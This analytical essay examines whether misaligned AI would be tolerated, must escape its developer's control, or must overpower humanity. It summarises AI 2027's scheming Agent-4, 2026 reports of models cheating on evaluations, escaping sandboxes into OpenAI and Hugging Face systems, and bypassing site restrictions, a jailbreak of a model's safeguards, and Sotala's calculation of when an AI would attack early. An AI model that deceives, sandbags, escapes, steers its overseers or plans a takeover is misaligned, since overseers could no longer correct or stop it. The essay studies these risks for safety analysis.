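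Competition raises c, because safety work takes time that a developer could spend making its system more capable. A developer that would happily take an extra six months for safety may feel unable to if it could lose its lead. Once it cuts back on safety, its rivals have more reason to do the same, and in the worst case this continues until each has either accepted more risk or dropped out.

Competition doesn't always lead to this. Pharmaceutical companies also compete to be first, and Carlsmith notes that they have not raced to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market pressure have raised the minimum standard. In the example, fines and lawsuits increase L, and a rule that makes every developer withdraw at the same time removes most of c, since no rival is left to take the customers. Carlsmith thinks it is an open empirical question how far AI will resemble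 medicine in this respect.

The number of developers matters even if they don't compete. If ten of them each take an independent 1% risk of disaster, which doesn't look particularly reckless on its own, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If they all take that risk every year for ten years, the chance is about 63%.

Developers will also differ in how cautious they are. Suppose there are twenty, and each is independently 95% likely to withdraw a dangerous system. The chance that all twenty do so is only about 36%. Those who go ahead will tend to be the ones who think the risk is lowest, possibly because they have made a mistake. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. He adds that developers who spend less on alignment may build more powerful systems sooner, which would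 leave the least careful developers with the strongest AI.

A single careless developer won't necessarily cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith expects a world with very capable AI to also have better defences against it, some of them run by well-behaved AI systems. His argument about numbers is therefore strongest where one bad system is enough to cause a disaster, or where every developer has the same fault.

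### Too useful to give up

The clever chimpanzees in Carlsmith's analogy could pass their tests honestly and seize power later. He also uses them to explain why people might let them out of the laboratory. If a new pandemic broke out and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, people would be under great pressure to ask for their help. The chimps could also help somebody win a Senate race or make a billion dollars, and anyone who refused their help would lose to someone who accepted it. Carlsmith thinks the temptation may be too strong even for people who know, or strongly suspect, that the chimps would turn on them in some realistic situation.

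People will therefore tolerate a fault only if the AI can still do useful work. The fault may appear only rarely, have caused little damage so far, or be something users can work around, as Greenblatt tried to do by giving his models checklists and reviewers. An AI system that designs good vaccines but would seize a laboratory under conditions that have never yet arisen is much harder to give up than a house-cleaning robot that kills cats, because people can already see the system's benefits while its harm is only predicted.

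### After the first warnings

Visible harm might change people's minds. The world has a mixed record here, and Carlsmith gives examples from both sides.

His discouraging example is climate change, where emitters had plenty of warning and continued to emit. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments were discussing it at a high level by the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s.

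Nuclear power is a more encouraging example, at least for anyone worried about too little caution. A few high-profile accidents contributed to a retreat from nuclear power in countries like the United States, and the retreat was so large that Carlsmith thinks it plausibly did more harm than good. He calls this kind of response a corrective feedback loop, in which an accident leads to recalls, new laws, stricter standards or even international bans, which change the decisions of developers who had no part in the accident. He also says that in 1950 he would have expected nuclear weapons to spread further than they have. People have largely refrained from cloning humans as well, and he thinks their reasons were mainly ethical.

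AI misbehaviour could resemble a nuclear accident, which is sudden, frightening and easy to blame on somebody, or global warming, which is slow and caused by billions of people. If it comes as a series of dramatic attacks, the nuclear precedent seems closer, and people would probably stop tolerating it. The climate precedent is more worrying if the misbehaviour is a steady background of fraud and error from systems that also make people rich, because people might keep using them.

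Feedback loops can also fail if AI systems become much more capable within months, because people then have little time to learn from one failure before the next. If safe methods are more expensive or reduce performance, a disadvantage researchers call an alignment tax, developers who use them fall behind those who don't. The warning signs may even disappear as systems get better at avoiding detection. Developers could then conclude that earlier systems misbehaved because they weren't capable enough, and that more capable ones no longer have the problem.

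Delay also makes correction more disruptive. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many hidden copies that people could remove it only by shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. They might know exactly what was wrong with it and still decide to leave it running. In the example's terms, c grows while people wait for better evidence about p.

### The race in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest story of a developer that keeps using an AI it has good reason to distrust. The scenario, published in April 2025, has two endings, "race" and "slowdown", which branch from the same decision. It is not a current forecast. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

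In the story, an American company called OpenBrain relies on a system called Agent-4 for its research and computer security. Agent-4 wants to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it cares about human preferences about as much as humans care about insects' preferences. An older model that monitors Agent-4 detects that it gets better at some alignment research when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. Probes for thoughts of deception and takeover also keep going off. But the probes give false alarms, and each finding might have an innocent explanation.

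OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and build a more transparent AI, but a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the government joins the company in an oversight committee, which votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick retraining removes the warning signs but doesn't fix the misalignment. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. When China offers large concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning. By 2029 everyone knows the AIs could overpower humanity if they chose to.

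The six who vote to continue could care about avoiding ruin and still vote that way if they found the evidence weak and believed that stopping would give China the lead. That makes the vote quite plausible, but it also means that they only suspect the AI is misaligned, rather than know it.

The story also depends on concealment. People keep using the AI after one discovery, but Agent-4 becomes more careful after the vote, and Agent-5 makes sure the committee never sees evidence that would make it stop. The scenario therefore supports the modest claim that a misaligned AI can remain in use after people find some evidence of its misalignment. It gives less support to the idea that people would keep using an AI whose plans they fully understood.

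A later scenario from the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind. With closer rivals, OpenBrain would lose more by stopping alone, though an agreement might also become more attractive.

### Small faults in everyday use

By 2026 developers had real examples of misbehaving AI systems. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its 475 runs on one set of hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

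In December the safety company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and each variant is repeated five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

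Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 8.0% and 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates were all from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Developers do sell systems with known faults of this kind, but that is weak evidence that they would accept a risk of catastrophe. Even a careful company, which would withdraw any model it thought might cause a catastrophe, might keep selling one that sometimes deletes the wrong file, because the expected loss is small and the model is useful. A reckless company might do the same, so we learn very little from these sales about how a developer would respond to a catastrophic risk.

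One reply is that such cheating is a sign of worse to come where more is at stake, a view quoted in the headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026). If so, companies may be accepting a larger risk than they realise. But they would then be mistaken about p, and so failing to recognise a danger rather than knowingly tolerating one.

### A withdrawal for a different reason

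On 12 June 2026, the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, and the company couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both for all users.

The reason was misuse. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The model was doing what a user asked, so this wasn't misalignment in the sense of an AI pursuing aims of its own.

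The two sides disagreed about how serious the workaround was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that much weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

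The episode suggests that commercial value alone doesn't make a system impossible to withdraw. A government removed a very valuable product within days, on disputed evidence and over its maker's objections. But the order lasted less than three weeks, and an order that covers one company leaves its rivals free to take the customers. The episode also can't show how people respond to misalignment.

### The Hugging Face incident

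The most serious case happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were mostly trying to find answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot".

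OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. When a related fault caused an outage in early July, the people handling it didn't understand what those signs meant. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways out. Part of the company had the evidence, but it didn't reach the people who needed it, so the agents hadn't successfully concealed their behaviour, and the company hadn't knowingly tolerated it.

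Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it quarantined the model that had led the attack, paused a major stage of training for its newest models and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began requiring monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says these measures caused significant cost and delay.

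It kept building such systems. The same announcement mentions an upcoming model called Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra was out by November. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were slowing or pausing some of their work, but neither was stopping.

Whether the later releases count as tolerance depends on how well OpenAI fixed the fault. The company says it is training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and guarding them better. It also found that models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate is consistent with an improvement, but Gray Swan tested different behaviour in a different setting, so its result can't establish that the new model would behave well in the July test.

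Fortune (2026) reported that the incident also led another company, Anthropic, to review 141,006 of its own test runs, where it found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet. Anthropic judged Claude's actions misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to their assigned exercises and in some cases tried to stop. It also said that Claude had not tried to hide any evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system the company then built that blocks attempted escapes in real time.

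More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data, sometimes on US government sites. The company considered the real-world effects minimal, but Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reported that it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access protects outsiders during tests, but it doesn't remove whatever made Claude work around the restrictions.

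These responses are better evidence of how companies would respond to dangerous misalignment than the sale of models that cheat on small tasks, because both companies thought the problem was serious and gave something up to deal with it. They are evidence against the idea that competition makes correction impossible. But the two rivals had similar troubles and were slowing down at the same time, so each had less to lose by being cautious than a company acting alone would.

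Both companies also had time to try again. OpenAI's first repair failed within days, which led to a break-in that people could investigate and contain. A developer whose system could cause a catastrophe might be just as willing to correct it but not get a second attempt.

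## Must an AI escape its developer's control?

Escape isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems had first escaped their test environment, and no catastrophe followed. Escape may still be necessary, because a developer can turn off an AI that runs only on the developer's computers, so the AI seems unable to do more harm than the developer will tolerate.

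A developer has several kinds of control over an AI and can lose some while keeping others. This argument treats control as a single thing that a developer either has or has lost.

### Four kinds of control

- Possession: the developer holds the only copies of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run the model.
- Shutdown: the developer can stop the model from running.
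- Authorisation: the developer decides which actions the model may take, either one at a time or by giving general permission.
- Steering: the developer's aims actually determine what the model's work brings about.

When an AI escapes, its developer loses control over shutdown and authorisation, at least for the escaped copy. But a developer can also lose this control without an escape. Thieves who steal the weights can run the model for their own purposes. A company that publishes its weights chooses to give up possession of every downloaded copy, along with control over its shutdown and authorisation.

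Steering is the kind of control that is easiest to lose without noticing. Suppose a company uses an AI system to plan its research. The only copy of the weights is on the company's servers, an engineer can cut the power at any time, and a committee must approve every experiment before it runs. Each month the system considers 2,000 possible experiments and proposes 40. The committee reads all 40 carefully, rejects two and approves the rest. But training has left the system with a fault. It slightly favours designs for future models that are harder for people to inspect, and it ranks experiments slightly lower if they might expose faults like its own.

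Each of the 38 approved experiments is sensible. The committee would see the pattern in the selection only if it looked through the 1,960 experiments the system left out, and it uses the system because it has no time to do that. After two years the company has a research programme it would never have chosen, although the AI has not lied or broken any rules. The company still possesses the AI, can shut it down and authorises the experiments, but it no longer steers the research.

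This is far from a catastrophe. An outside scientist might notice the gap, or the company might compare the list with one from a different AI, and the company could be steering again within a month. Losing the ability to steer becomes dangerous only if the loss lasts and the AI is steering something very important.

### Released, or never needing to leave

Sotala lists three ways an AI could become able to act autonomously. It could escape by manipulating people or exploiting a technical weakness. People could release it voluntarily. Or it could remain confined but end up effectively in control.

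Sotala gives five reasons for voluntary release, of which the economic one is the most developed. A business might run better with an AI in charge, and its competitors might then have to do the same. In his earlier post, he concedes that a malfunctioning AI could do a company enormous damage, which should make established firms cautious. But he thinks this caution gives start-ups an opening, since they might beat the established firms by handing control to an AI.

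The other four reasons are less commercial. Criminals or terrorists might release an AI to do harm. Someone might think it wrong to confine an AI, perhaps because they had come to see it as something like their child. Developers might trust an AI because they thought it too weak to be dangerous or believed it shared human values. And someone who was dying or losing a war might free a dangerous AI for even a small chance that it would save them.

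Any of these releases could give an AI the resources it would otherwise have to escape to get, but they differ in whether someone keeps an off switch and would use it. A company that puts an AI in charge to make money keeps the switch and has a good reason to use it if the AI starts losing money. Somebody who frees an AI on principle would presumably give up the switch too. A terrorist might keep it but never use it to protect anyone. Developers who trust their AI have a working switch but see no reason to use it, so it protects people only if something changes the developers' minds.

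Carlsmith makes a similar distinction between intentional and unintentional deployment, which affects how people respond. A developer whose AI has escaped is alarmed and looking for it, while one that launched its AI deliberately hopes it does well.

Deployment can also happen in stages. Carlsmith's example is the language model GPT-3, which its developer offered first to a few people and then more widely through an interface that the developer still controlled. He describes many decisions that each give a system somewhat more influence. A developer could therefore hand over a great deal of power without making one big decision to do so.

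### The adviser nobody dares to reject

Sotala's example of confined control is an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. The company has kept every formal power over the AI, including the power to ignore it.

The manager's incentives explain a lot of this. Suppose that if a manager rejects good advice, she loses her job, which costs her 100. If she follows bad advice, she did what everyone else would have done, and the embarrassment costs her only 10. Let q be the probability that the advice is bad. She does better by rejecting it only when

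10 × q > 100 × (1 − q), which means q > 0.91.

So she needs to be about 91% sure that the AI is wrong to reject its advice. If following bad advice and rejecting good advice harm the company equally, it would want her to reject the advice whenever she was more than 50% sure. Between 50% and 91%, she follows advice she thinks is probably bad. If the AI has a perfect record, she will rarely be even 50% sure that it is wrong.

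Sotala adds that people may lack the time, ability or confidence to check the advice. He cites Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that bureaucrats often follow procedures exactly to avoid blame for the result. Following an AI's recommendations would protect them even better.

A company that understood this could change the incentives by promising never to punish a reasonable objection, or by paying some of its staff to argue against the AI. The adviser also controls only choices that look reasonable. A manager who would approve the sale of a subsidiary on its advice would still refuse to send all the company's money to an unknown account. The adviser could bring about something terrible only if each step towards it seemed acceptable, or if its owners became less careful as they became more successful. Sotala's scenario about Google's strategic adviser has some of both, because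 the advice makes the company richer while its actions become increasingly questionable.

I think this makes the adviser a convincing example of lost steering and a weaker one of catastrophe.

 

### Use inside the developer

AI companies usually use their most advanced systems internally first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to use some systems only internally, possibly for as long as those systems are in use. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company that automates their work may pull further ahead of its rivals, and it may prefer not to share the system responsible.

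Internal use doesn't fit neatly into Carlsmith's categories. It isn't unintentional, because the developer has authorised it, but he usually counts a system as deployed only once it has left the laboratory.

The kind of work an AI does matters more than where it runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines "privileged tasks" as those that materially shape a developer's research or infrastructure. They include AI research, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining the systems used to build and run the developer's models. An AI that does all this influences what its successor learns and how people judge the successor's safety.

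A fault could therefore spread without any model escaping its developer's control. Suppose a system with a misaligned habit writes training examples for the next model, which picks up the habit. The old system also helps design the new model's safety tests, and leaves out a test for the habit because it doesn't treat the habit as a fault. The company then sells the new model to millions of people. Turning off the old system at that point would not remove the fault from the new model.

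Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that misalignment is rare in today's models but could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also considers the opposite outcome, in which well-aligned models find safety methods that people have missed.

Stix and colleagues focus on a more hostile version, in which a company unknowingly uses a scheming AI to automate its research and the AI gathers access and resources through that work. This route doesn't require escape, but it relies heavily on concealment. The inherited habit requires neither, though the company's other tests would have to miss the problem.

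Outsiders are badly placed to help when a company uses an AI system internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), most legal obligations begin when a company releases a system externally, and internal use gives regulators no comparable signal. Some of these obligations may still apply to internal use, because Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include more than a public release. The company's own staff also see the system every day and may know its faults better than any customer would.

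### How much authority AI has in 2026

Real authority is power that people have knowingly given an AI to act or decide in the world. An AI that only gives advice has the least, since its recommendations take effect only if a person carries them out. An AI that acts with approval does the work itself, but someone has to agree before the work takes effect. When an AI acts without approval, people can at most watch and intervene.

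Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic. In May 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Engineers direct and review much of this work, so it is mostly action with approval. But the typical engineer now merges eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who used to spend four hours a week reviewing code would need 32 hours to review eight times as much with the same care. (Anthropic warns that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.)

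An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This check is useful but not independent, since a Claude model may miss the same faults that another Claude model missed when writing the code.

In one study, Claude agents had much more freedom. People chose the problem and the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and methods were scored by how much of the gap between the two models' performance they recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

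People still make most decisions about what to work on, and Anthropic has some evidence that they should. It asked its models to suggest a next step at 129 points where a researcher had gone off course. A Claude model acting as judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

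In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research AI performs and how well people oversee its actions. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A person can still approve the results of work that Claude leads, so the 26% figure doesn't measure how many decisions go unchecked.

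METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November. It drew on internal data and staff interviews, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, puts the range at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and notes that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

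A very good tool can speed up research without deciding anything, so faster progress doesn't show that AI has more authority. METR's description of the work is more relevant. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

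Elsewhere, the available numbers mostly measure how much work AI does rather than how much control it has. Google was already using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024, according to Stix and colleagues. Programmers saved about a billion code changes on the hosting service GitHub in 2025, and by mid-2026 the service was receiving 275 million a week, a surge that Anthropic links to AI. A company could let AI write nearly all its code but have people approve every line, or let it write very little code but control the payroll.

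Financial companies have let software act without approval for longer. Sotala points to algorithmic trading, in which they trust programs with enormous sums even though mistakes can be very expensive. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million.

Sotala's military examples also date from about 2012, so they don't show how much authority AI has now. The US military then hoped to move its operators from being "in the loop", where a person must order each potentially lethal action, to being "on the loop", where a person supervises and can intervene. Some missile defence systems already gave operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Accepting the plan formally counts as approval, but an operator with so little time and no other source of information may have little choice but to trust the machine.

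These weapons followed preprogrammed steps and had no aims of their own. They are evidence that speed can turn approval into a formality, but not that armies would give broad authority to an AI that makes its own plans.

### Authority that follows a record

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people can keep AI's authority within safe limits. They expect AI to transform society the way electricity did, over decades and under human control.

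They argue that capability is different from power. An AI can be extremely good at a task and still have little power, because its power depends on what people connect it to and let it do. Even if nobody can stop AI from becoming more capable, people can still limit its power.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to grant authority gradually, requiring a system to perform reliably where less is at stake before it makes consequential decisions. They use this to challenge a well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They argue that a system that understood its instructions so badly would fail at minor tasks, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

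People can control an AI without checking its every action. They can audit it, monitor it, give it only the permissions a task needs, and install automatic cut-outs like those on other dangerous machines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI in these ways. They think that businesses will want this control because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes, and that regulation can strengthen the incentive. Self-driving cars are an encouraging example. Cruise lost its permission to operate driverless cars in California after one of them dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and it later closed its robotaxi business. Its more careful rival, Waymo, expanded.

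Some of what happened at Anthropic fits this account. The company gave Claude more work as Claude improved, and staff had to correct Claude less often. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, although a Claude model judged which attempts succeeded.

A good record is limited evidence, however. If a system makes 3,000 decisions without a serious failure, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%, provided future decisions resemble past ones. But if a fault appears only when the system has a real opportunity to gain power, and none of the 3,000 decisions offered one, the record provides almost no evidence about that fault. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply to the paperclip story works well against an AI that misunderstands what people want, but less well against one that understands perfectly and behaves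 well until its situation changes. They do consider AI that deceives its testers, but regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and after deployment.

Carlsmith notes that most technologies became safe through many failures, such as plane crashes and exploding rockets, which engineers could study. That method suits failures that stay contained, but not an engineered virus, where a single leak could be a disaster. He thinks a power-seeking AI would be more like the virus.

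Another problem is that the adviser's perfect record has led people to stop checking its advice. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that an organisation should limit a system's permissions however good its record is. That answer is strong if organisations do so. The disagreement is largely about whether they will keep limits in place that have never yet been needed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case looks strongest in fields like medicine and aviation, where regulators demand evidence and mistakes lead to lawsuits. It looks weaker inside AI laboratories, where the law requires much less before a company uses a system. In about fifteen months, Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code to most of it. This wasn't necessarily reckless, since code is easier to test and undo than surgery, but it is much faster than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect for more dangerous uses.

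### The working off switch

The best remaining argument that escape is necessary is that a developer may still be able to shut down an AI that has a lot of authority. A developer that holds the only copy of a misaligned model can simply stop running it, and so is in a far better position than one searching for copies on unknown computers around the world.

The switch prevents a catastrophe if somebody sees a reason to use it, acts in time and accepts the consequences, and if stopping the AI also stops the harm. Knight Capital was running its own software on its own systems and could have stopped it at any moment, but the firm lost $440 million in the roughly 45 minutes it took to work out what was wrong. With the inherited habit, stopping the AI wouldn't stop the harm, because the fault has already passed to another model. The developer can turn that model off too, if nobody else has a copy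 yet, but first it has to discover the fault.

The more people depend on an AI, the more disruptive it is to turn it off. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". People in that position could still turn the AI off, but they would then have to maintain a large body of code they did not write and may not understand.

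In the earlier example of the developer's decision, withdrawal paid if the possible loss was more than 3,000, in millions of dollars. Now suppose that the gain from continued use is still 10, but that after three years of dependence the further cost of withdrawing has grown from 20 to 500, because most of the company's work would stop:

0.01 × L > 10 + 500, which means L > 51,000.

The company would now turn the AI off only if the possible loss were more than twice what the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing directly. The off switch works as well as before, and the evidence of danger is the same.

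But a company that depends on an AI can still turn it off, even at a loss. It can prepare by keeping an older model in reserve, having staff practise working without AI, and dividing important jobs between systems so that turning one off doesn't stop everything. Hospitals keep paper procedures for when their computers fail. And if the evidence of an approaching catastrophe were overwhelming, the people in charge would have their own lives to consider, and 500 would seem a small loss. Dependence is more likely to prevent a shutdown when the evidence is disputed or the danger seems remote. It would be harder to overcome if a whole society depended on AI, since no single company could then restore the old way of working.

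Escape is therefore not strictly necessary, but it protects an AI from being stopped more reliably than the alternatives do. Once an AI has escaped, its developer can't stop it, even with perfect evidence of the problem and the will to act. An AI that hasn't escaped remains dangerous only while people fail to see the problem, can't react quickly enough or choose to leave it running, and any of these could change before the damage becomes permanent.

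## Must an AI overpower humanity?

People may try to stop an AI whether or not it has escaped. In the takeover chain, they fail because the AI overpowers them, which means that it defeats their resistance or they give up because they can see that they would lose. For example, a robber who points a gun at a bank clerk and leaves with the money has overpowered the clerk without firing a shot.

An AI could do enormous harm without overpowering anyone. It could cause a disaster by accident. It could also get its way because people choose to obey it, even though they are free to ignore it and could stop if it proved untrustworthy. Or people could come to depend on it, as a city depends on its water company, which couldn't defeat the city in a fight. In any of these cases, the AI might lose as soon as people seriously opposed it.

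How much power an AI would need to cause a catastrophe depends on what counts as one. Some people use AI "doom" to mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

### Killing millions without winning

Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but the idea of an AI strong enough to dominate the world is older. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would also be better at designing even cleverer machines, and that this could continue until machines left people far behind.

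An AI would need only a major strategic advantage to cause mass casualties. Sotala sets the threshold for a catastrophe at ten million deaths, and Covid-19 killed roughly 15 million people in its first two years without any strategy. An AI could reach the threshold with one dangerous skill, such as designing pathogens or breaking into computers, even if it were bad at everything else. The skill needn't be superhuman. Sotala points out that anyone authorised to launch a nuclear power's weapons could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence.

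The difference between the two advantages is clearest when an attack also destroys the attacker. Suppose an AI releases a virus that kills a billion people, and the data centres it runs on then fail because too few engineers are left to maintain them. The AI has caused a catastrophe, but it hasn't dominated the world because it no longer exists.

It may seem that a clever AI would wait until it was sure of winning. Sotala's answer is that waiting is risky if other AIs are also preparing to act. Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over if it attacks today. In a year it would have a 60% chance, but only if no rival moves first, and it thinks there is a 95% chance that one will. Waiting then gives it a 5% chance of getting its opportunity and a 60% chance of using it successfully, or 3% altogether. It does better by attacking today, even though it will almost certainly fail. In general,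 an AI that cares only about its chance of success attacks early when

p(now) > p(later) × (1 − r),

where r is the probability that a rival moves first. With these figures, it would wait if r were below about 92%.

In Sotala's "wars of the desperate AIs", many systems make this calculation. Some may not want to rule, and may only want to be safe from defeat by a stronger AI. People eventually contain them all, but the scenario still reaches this endpoint if ten million people die first.

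An AI with such poor prospects might prefer to negotiate. Most human conflicts don't end in war, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided. But to make a deal, the AI would have to reveal that it has aims of its own and trust people not to retrain it. Developers who want to prevent early attacks therefore have a reason to make believable promises not to retrain an AI that reveals its aims.

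A weaker AI can also be more deadly. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt suggests that a takeover by less powerful AIs would probably kill a larger share of people, since those AIs would be less sure of succeeding without killing more of their opponents. A much stronger AI might kill almost nobody, and sparing people might even help it keep human allies for a while. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. Even if people win a war against an AI, it may leave them less able to cooperate against the next dangerous one, which Sotala thinks is one way a catastrophe could grow into something worse.

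### Domination without a war

Permanently disempowering humanity is harder than causing mass casualties, because the survivors of a failed attack would still run the world. A decisive strategic advantage would be enough to disempower them, and it doesn't have to involve fighting. Pimpale redefines it as the ability, and a plausible willingness, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. His example is an international treaty that sets up a single joint AI project and harshly punishes countries that break the rules. The project's leaders would have a decisive advantage without open violence, although the threat of force would usually back it up.

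Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, work even if everybody knows about them, because a country can often get what it wants by threatening to use them. Others, such as a hidden swarm of drones, work only while they are secret. Pimpale expects secret capabilities to cause more harm, because their owner has to use them to gain anything. An AI that could openly demonstrate overwhelming strength might therefore overpower humanity with very few deaths.

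Those who have such an advantage may choose not to use it. Early in the Cold War, before the Soviet Union could effectively retaliate, several senior American officers favoured a nuclear attack on it. Eisenhower refused, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." A misaligned AI might not object to so many deaths.

An AI might also never gain a decisive advantage. Designing a new weapon takes intelligence, but building it can also take factories, electricity and slow physical experiments. The victim of an attack might still launch a few nuclear missiles. Secrets leak, and governments that saw a rival approaching domination would have a reason to sabotage its data centres first. Pimpale adds that today's AI systems would probably take months or years, rather than hours, to become vastly more intelligent than people, so several projects could stay close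 together without any getting far enough ahead. These would be good reasons to worry less if an AI had to dominate the world to disempower humanity.

### Many systems and no ruler

Carlsmith thinks AIs could disempower humanity without any single AI being dominant, and compares people's position to that of chimpanzees. No human or human institution rules the world, and humans fight each other constantly, but chimpanzees still have no say in what happens to them. Many misaligned systems of similar strength could leave people with no say in the same way. Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be "tenuous" if practically all the most capable systems sought power in misaligned ways, and if those systems drove and controlled most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth. Both conditions could hold without any one system being far ahead of the rest.

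People, unlike chimpanzees, can negotiate. If AI systems are competing with one another, some of them may want human allies, and people could support one system in return for protection from another. But this works only while people have something to offer. Carlsmith also warns that systems with quite different goals might cooperate against humans, and that copies of one system might coordinate much better than human groups do.

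Carlsmith suggests that misaligned AIs could gain most of their power through peaceful trade. If companies run by such AIs owned 1% of the world's productive assets and made excellent products, their assets might grow by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%. After about 30 years, the AI-run companies would own half of everything without having stolen anything, and the assets that people control would have more than doubled. Sotala likewise argues that AIs could gain a decisive advantage gradually, as society automates more of its work, without any sudden leap in ability.

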